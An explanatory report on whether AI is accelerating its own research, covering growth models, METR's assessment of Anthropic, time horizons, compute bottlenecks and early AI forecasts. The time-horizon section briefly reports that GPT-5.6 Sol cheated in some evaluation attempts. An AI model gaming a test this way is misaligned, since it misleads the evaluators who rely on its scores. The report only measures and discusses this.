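Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so no finite set of measurements can show that it will. Ord describes an ability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, ability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which is faster than exponential but never infinite. Measurements of p are still evidence about the near future, especially if they also show whether p is rising or falling.

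Li and colleagues study the easier task of telling acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and more often as ability rises. They assume p = 1.39 and an initial doubling time of roughly four and a half months, and stress that the results are illustrations, not forecasts. If progress consists of countless tiny improvements, ability becomes infinite after 16.7 months. If each improvement doubles ability, this takes 19 months on average, with a 90 per cent chance of taking between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

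The size of the improvements also affects how much warning people would get. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the initial rate, sees every improvement, and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of error. If each improvement adds 1 per cent to ability, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves ten months on average before the singularity. If each improvement doubles ability, the observer needs only nine, but these take about 17 months and leave less than two months. Real observers would do worse, since they see only published models and papers and don't know the initial rate.

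Uncertainty about p matters even more. If p could be anywhere just above 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even though each value of p gives a finite date, because values very close to 1 give extremely distant dates. Forecasters who use these equations should therefore report a median or a range.

### What the equations leave out

In the simplest models, labour is the only input to AI research, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments became the limiting factor while the supply of chips stayed fixed, extra artificial researchers would have no chips on which to test their ideas. λ would in effect fall to zero, and p would fall to 1 − β, which is below 1. Chan and colleagues report that, on limited data, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They think nobody knows whether experiments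 must grow that much, since researchers can already predict some results from very small tests.

They name three other obstacles. Training data may run short in fields where machines can't check their own answers. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, in which case progress would be limited by how fast people work. And the longest training runs take three months or more, which limits how short one kind of generation time can be unless laboratories can improve a finished model without retraining it.

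Holding the supply of chips fixed also leaves out two feedback loops that could strengthen an explosion. AI could design better chips, and it could help to build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives better chip technology about 65 per cent and greater chip production about 80 per cent. These figures are the research organisation's judgements, not calculated results.

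*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of money, since a richer economy can pay for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Six years would be too early if the simulation lets improvements take effect immediately, because new chip factories take years to build. That delay also makes the feedback loops that Forethought considers most likely to sustain acceleration among the slowest.

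People can also change the exponent deliberately. Li and colleagues consider a laboratory that diverts artificial researchers from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. With r at 1.386, growth falls to an ordinary exponential if the diverted share rises with ability, reaching 47 per cent when ability is ten times its starting level and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times.

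The least realistic assumption may be that many weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A laboratory that doubles efficiency gets more research on the tasks its AI can already do, but the AI may still be unable to do Radford's job.

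## Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI research is probably speeding itself up, but nobody yet knows whether the acceleration can sustain itself. The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025 and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. For an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI would have to contribute more to the next, so that the pace kept rising.

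### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because a count of lines ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

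Writing code is only part of research. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June they had worked fewer hours than the people. However, these hours measure how much the agents were used, and they include time spent on bad ideas. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention,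 and agents did very little high-level planning.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the same small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

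In a harder test, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

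Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated the AI's choice better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64 per cent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, if the judging model is reliable.

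Neither company claims that overall progress has sped up as much as these figures might suggest. OpenAI gave no overall number and expected the pace of research to lag behind its counts of code and experiments. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the speedup had already exceeded two.

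### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizons give an outside measure of what AI systems can do. METR pays skilled people to do software and research tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It gives the same tasks to AI systems and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

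The early values in the table below come from a review on the blog emptysqua.re, and the later ones come from Anthropic, Understanding AI and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| System | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
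| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, and Chan and colleagues put it at about three. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, it would have to double between three and four times to reach a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours. That would happen in early 2027 at the fastest of these rates and in spring 2028 at the slowest.

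METR's measurements became much less reliable as the values became more interesting. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few successes or failures can greatly change a leading model's score. David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR (2026) had already expanded its task set in January, but the latest models could do most of the new tasks too.

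GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, has three values because it cheated in some attempts. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those attempts out, and over 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The choice of scoring rule can shift the result by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

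Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would show only how capable the systems are. They could be improving faster because AI helps build them, or because companies are spending more on chips and have found better training methods.

### What happens to developers' output

Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

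The original trial measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from that trial finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent sooner. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason for caution. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because accurate answers are hard to get. It also objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions.

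*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the additional code worked, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers who have to double a count can do so partly by splitting their work into smaller changes.

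Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Most of the additional coding activity therefore did not reach users as new software, at least during the period they studied.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

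Suppose an engineer spends half the week coding and half on other work, such as choosing what to build, checking it and waiting for results. If every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding would only double the number of finished projects and the amount of code. Under the same assumptions, the amount of code could rise eightfold only if coding had taken up seven-eighths of the week.

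Anthropic's engineers probably did not spend seven-eighths of their time coding, so some of the new code must be for work that nobody would have done before. The company reports that its staff use Claude for such work, building exploratory tools and clearing up old problems. This included more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of progress would be too generous.

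In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa modelled what the eightfold rise could mean. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, since most of the time saved would go to the other work. If they are easier to substitute, a much smaller speed-up in coding would produce the same amount of code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis, but it shows that the same increase in code could reflect very different gains in research.

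Even when researchers produce more, AI progress speeds up by less, because they still have to wait for training runs and share a limited number of chips. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it would be enough for researchers to work five times as fast. A true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace by Redwood's estimate, but raised it much less by Anthropic's.

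### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to avoid these conversions by measuring how quickly the models themselves improved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

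Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, largely because they made different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Elo ratings in chess have the same problem, because the shape of the progress depends on the scale.

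When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Such estimates also depend on where the analyst divides the data. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's figures from the spring. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the index grew 1.86 times as fast as before. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, the figure is 4.28 times, because Mythos Preview's large jump then dominates a very short period. The next model, Opus 4.7, was back near the old trend. METR's estimate is more credible because it covers a year and includes later unreleased models.

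Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can't check part of the basis for this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gives readers another reason to want the data.

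*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

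By October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the staff were even roughly right, the contrast with a doubling of overall progress suggests that research has other bottlenecks.

The pace of AI progress can almost double because people find a better method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI wrote only a small share of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that three of four measures of progress had accelerated, and that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted these three better than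 a single accelerating curve. METR's case that AI caused the more recent acceleration therefore depends on its interviews and the redacted data as well as on the curve.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

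### Estimates of the returns to research

A doubled pace at a company with many human researchers doesn't show what would happen if AI did all the research. That depends on whether the returns to research, r, are above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles AI efficiency.

The first careful estimates of r, the returns to research, were mixed. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found values above and below 1 for different kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson judged in 2025 that r for AI software was probably above 1. The 2026 simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also relies on estimates of the returns to research, so its dates can be no more reliable than those estimates.

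Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill (2025), who studied three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues use averages of the central estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about 17 months of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. Their equation reaches infinity two months later, which is a good reason to distrust it well before then.

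The data have several weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. That count can miss contributors from neighbouring fields or include people who did not contribute, and either error can push r up or down. They measured progress by the reduction in computing needed to train a model of a given ability, but the size of an artificial workforce depends more directly on the computing needed to run each model.

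Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements work well only on large models, so part of the progress that the estimates attribute to research may have come from more chips. In that case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. All the estimates come from a time when people did the research, and the number of researchers grew far more slowly than it would in an intelligence explosion.

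### Will experiments run short of computing power?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. In one test of AI research, systems used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. If AI were as good as an expert at such work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They would all need chips to test their ideas.

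Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In the table, the computing power for experiments stays fixed while research labour grows. Labour and computing start with equal weight, and research output starts at 1.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
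|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

Adding researchers can at most double research output when σ is 0.5. When σ is 2, a thousand times the labour produces 266 times the research, because choosing experiments better makes up for running few of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From the size of this response, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour could replace computing quite easily and an explosion would be possible.

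Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers learn little from small experiments and need ones nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

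Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from only 27 yearly observations, and the companies do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the version with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also doubtful because accounting for the size of the leading models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the estimate were correct.

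The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from very small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit on research without removing it, so the conditions for an explosion don't change. For an explosion to happen, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit either, because they improve the leading models as much as the experiments. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might turn to methods that depend less on computing, or find improvements that need no experiments.

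In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the freed computing went to other models. This suggests that the company had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. It doesn't show how useful the extra experiments were, which is what σ depends on. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic during the next year.

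### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has combined many of these quantities in a simulation called the AI Futures Model. In its first stage, AI learns to automate coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the ability to choose experiments likely to be informative. In the third, AI systems do the research and improve themselves until they are far better than people. Growth in chips, human staff and spending also drives progress throughout.

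The date of the first stage depends heavily on METR's time horizons. The model's user has to decide how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace human programmers, and whether the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate or speed up. Uncertainty in METR's measurements therefore makes the forecast uncertain too. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon is 11 hours, full automation of coding is several doublings further away than if it is 270 hours.

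Once coding is automated in the model, progress is limited by the computing available for experiments and by research taste, meaning how well researchers use that computing. What happens next depends mainly on taste. Progress accelerates explosively if each improvement in AI raises its research taste enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If taste improves more slowly, automated coding produces a burst of progress that fades. Redwood reports that in this model, researchers would have to work about eight times as fast to double overall progress, between Redwood's own estimate of five and Anthropic's of about forty.

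The model's emphasis on taste fits the laboratories' accounts of what work people still do. Taste is also the part with the least evidence, since Anthropic's 129 selected moments are a very small basis for estimating how fast judgement improves. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model (METR, 2026), which makes it easier to see which assumption produces a result but still needs a value for how fast AI's research ability will rise.

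### Telling an explosion from a one-off speed-up

If METR repeats its assessment in October 2027 and finds that Anthropic is still improving its models at twice the rate of 2024 and 2025, AI will have provided a large gain that has not compounded. If the rate has risen to four times that of 2024 and 2025, while staff and computing power have grown no faster than before, the feedback is getting stronger. A further rise in 2028 would be stronger evidence, particularly if the doubling time of AI efficiency had also shortened and no new training method explained the change.

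Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter condition, that AI should be able to accelerate its own progress even if human labour and computing power for training stopped growing. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not reached this level but are probably approaching it. Laboratories could test parts of the condition directly by randomly assigning some teams more AI labour and others more chips for experiments, then comparing what each discovered. This would give a far better estimate of σ than 27 observations of company spending.

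The clearest evidence against an explosion would be a laboratory in which AI did nearly all the research but the pace of improvement did not increase. Long queues for chips would suggest that computing power was the obstacle, while a growing backlog of unreviewed results would suggest that human review was. Anthropic also describes the possibility that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. It considers this unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off so far. Progress might also continue on tasks that a computer can score but stall on the rest. METR's estimate would not show such a stall because it covers only well-specified tasks.

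Familiar figures such as the share of code that AI writes would settle little by themselves. That share can't rise much above its present level, and it could reach 100 per cent with or without an explosion. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report the share of research contributions that come from AI, how fast their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could then estimate r for a laboratory in which AI does much of the work, instead of inferring it from papers that people wrote.

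## Why did Simon and other early forecasters miss their dates?

Early forecasters missed their dates mainly because they judged how hard intelligence would be to build by the first tasks computers could do well. Those tasks, such as proving theorems in logic, had exact rules. Recognising a face or understanding a sentence turned out to be much harder, and the computers of the time had far too little computing power for the methods that eventually worked. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates for AI, but they don't show that human-level AI is impossible.

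### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had prepared it with Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
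- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

They also said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They gave no date for this larger claim.

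Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's evidence. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written a program that discovered proofs in logic. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a third designed small electric motors. Simon warned his audience that such successes were still very few.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Simon and Newell had allowed ten years, but it took almost forty. Their prediction about mathematics is harder to date because they didn't say how important the theorem had to be. The AI proofs of 2026 would satisfy almost anyone, but a less demanding judge could choose an earlier result.

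The music prediction has the same problem. Simon reported that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. Read generously, the prediction had nearly come true before he made it. To judge it strictly, we would need to know which critics had to approve and how strongly.

The prediction about psychology failed. Simon regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, but the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein call that a bold claim for almost anyone else. If the claim still seemed bold decades later, most psychological theories in 1967 can't have been computer programs.

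In a 1998 email, Simon (1998) called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion the year before, and Simon deserves credit for expecting such a victory when chess programs could barely play. But his prediction included a ten-year limit, and without it nobody could have proved him wrong.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. People often give the date as 1965 because Simon (1965) republished it in *The shape of automation for men and management*. The reading list in *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* gives that book and *The New Science of Management Decision*, from 1960, as the same work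 under two titles. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines were nowhere near that capable in either year.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. He listed work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

Comparative advantage depends on what a worker gives up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or repair two roofs in a day, while a person can write one report or repair one roof. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each roof it repairs, while the person gives up only one. The two therefore get more done if the roofs are left to the person.

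The passage doesn't weaken Simon's forecast, because people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything. Simon distinguished between what machines would be able to do and what it would be economical to have them do. He was wrong about what they would be able to do, but his guess about the economics was more perceptive, since rough physical surroundings did prove especially difficult for machines.

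### Turing, Good, Minsky and Vinge

Simon was not unusually optimistic for his time. The table gives the best-known forecasts of machine intelligence from before 2000, leaving out Kurzweil's.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer fools questioners 30% of the time | about 2000 | Missed, but achieved by 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | by 1967 | Missed, but a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
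| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work | by 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | within a generation | Missed |
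| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, if he predicted it |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open until the end of 2030 |

Turing came closest, with a fifty-year forecast that took at most 75 years to come true. He expected the questioning to last five minutes, and in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games GPT-4.5 passed as the human 36 per cent of the time, even without instructions to play a character.

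Good's dates moved further away as time passed. In 1959 he expected an artificial brain in about 20 years, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 24. To his credit, he stated his uncertainty, but his ranges were too narrow. His 1959 range was about 13 to 30 years, provided that anyone built such a machine within a century. His 1965 forecast gave only a probability above one half, so a single miss can't refute it.

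Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research in the United States, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. The word "may" makes that claim almost impossible to refute. He was bolder in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that should have happened by 1997. A computer could beat the world chess champion that year, but none could hold an ordinary conversation.

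Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast in the table. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and that it would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Muehlhauser collected reasons to doubt this account. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and later called it made up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described a robot moving through corridors although nobody had shown him the robot doing this. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

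Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no evidence that either man used such a range before 1977, so it may not reflect what they thought in 1970. This range is a safer forecast than the one in *Life*, but it excludes very little.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not happen before 2005. Predicting that it would happen by 2030 was harder, and that deadline is still four years away.

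### What did they get wrong?

Many early AI researchers thought that chess was close to the core of human intelligence, and that anyone who could program it well would understand the rest. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls this a reasonable mistake. It examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. The organisers were among the world's best experts on computing, and they were used to solving hard problems with simple models. Computers were already doing calculations that had previously required highly skilled people, so nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding English would be harder.

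Researchers later called this reversal Moravec's paradox. Seeing and moving take far more computation than abstract reasoning, even though people find them easier. Vision feels easy because the brain does most of the work unconsciously, so introspection is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

But some forecasters saw this difficulty and still gave dates that were much too early. In 1962 Good wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which couldn't play draughts at all. He thought a machine equal to a human baby would probably cost many times more than the lizard, and one equal to the baby Newton only a little more than that. He guessed the project would cost between about $50 million and $5 billion and would succeed in 1978. He had identified a hard problem but had no way of estimating how long it would take to solve.

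Computing power was easier to estimate. The IBM 701, which one of the Dartmouth organisers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran one of the leading chess programs of 1957. In 1961 Minsky doubted that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he said it remained possible.

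A forecaster in the 1960s could have done better with figures that were already public. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that the brain had about ten billion neurons and that simulated networks had at most a few thousand. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the gap was between 21 and 22 doublings. Kurzweil found that computing doubled every two years between 1950 and 1966. At that rate, closing the gap would have taken about 43 years, until 2006. The calculation is crude, because neither the number of neurons nor the amount of computing measures intelligence, but it would have ruled out the predicted dates of 1967 and 1978.

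Shannon was much more cautious than Simon. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no component had a simple, easily described function. He expected heuristic programs, which search for solutions with rules of thumb, to make remarkable advances within ten or twenty years. But he said machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

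John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was not persuaded either. In 1961, Minsky offered to bet that computers would read print, and eventually handwriting, faster than people. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

Vague targets made it harder for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, though they didn't cause the early dates. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to be judged for accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more useful. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. That forecast had failed by the end of 1963, which gave anyone who had noted it good reason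 to doubt Simon's date.

### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did note such dates. According to Brey (2001), the American research organisation RAND hired him to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern throughout the field: an early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties.

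Dreyfus's clearest example of early progress that stalled was machine translation. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many concluded that a working translator would soon follow. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is. The problems researchers solved first had been the easy ones. In chess, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, though Ganascia dates the defeat to 1965. Dreyfus remarked that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

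Dreyfus also tried to explain why progress had stopped. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece on the board, because the whole position draws attention to it. People can also leave the meaning of a word vague until the context settles it, and they can see which parts of a problem are essential. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer can do none of these things, because it has to work through definite facts one by one. He concluded that different activities had different prospects:

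| Activity | Dreyfus's expectation for digital computers |
|---|---|
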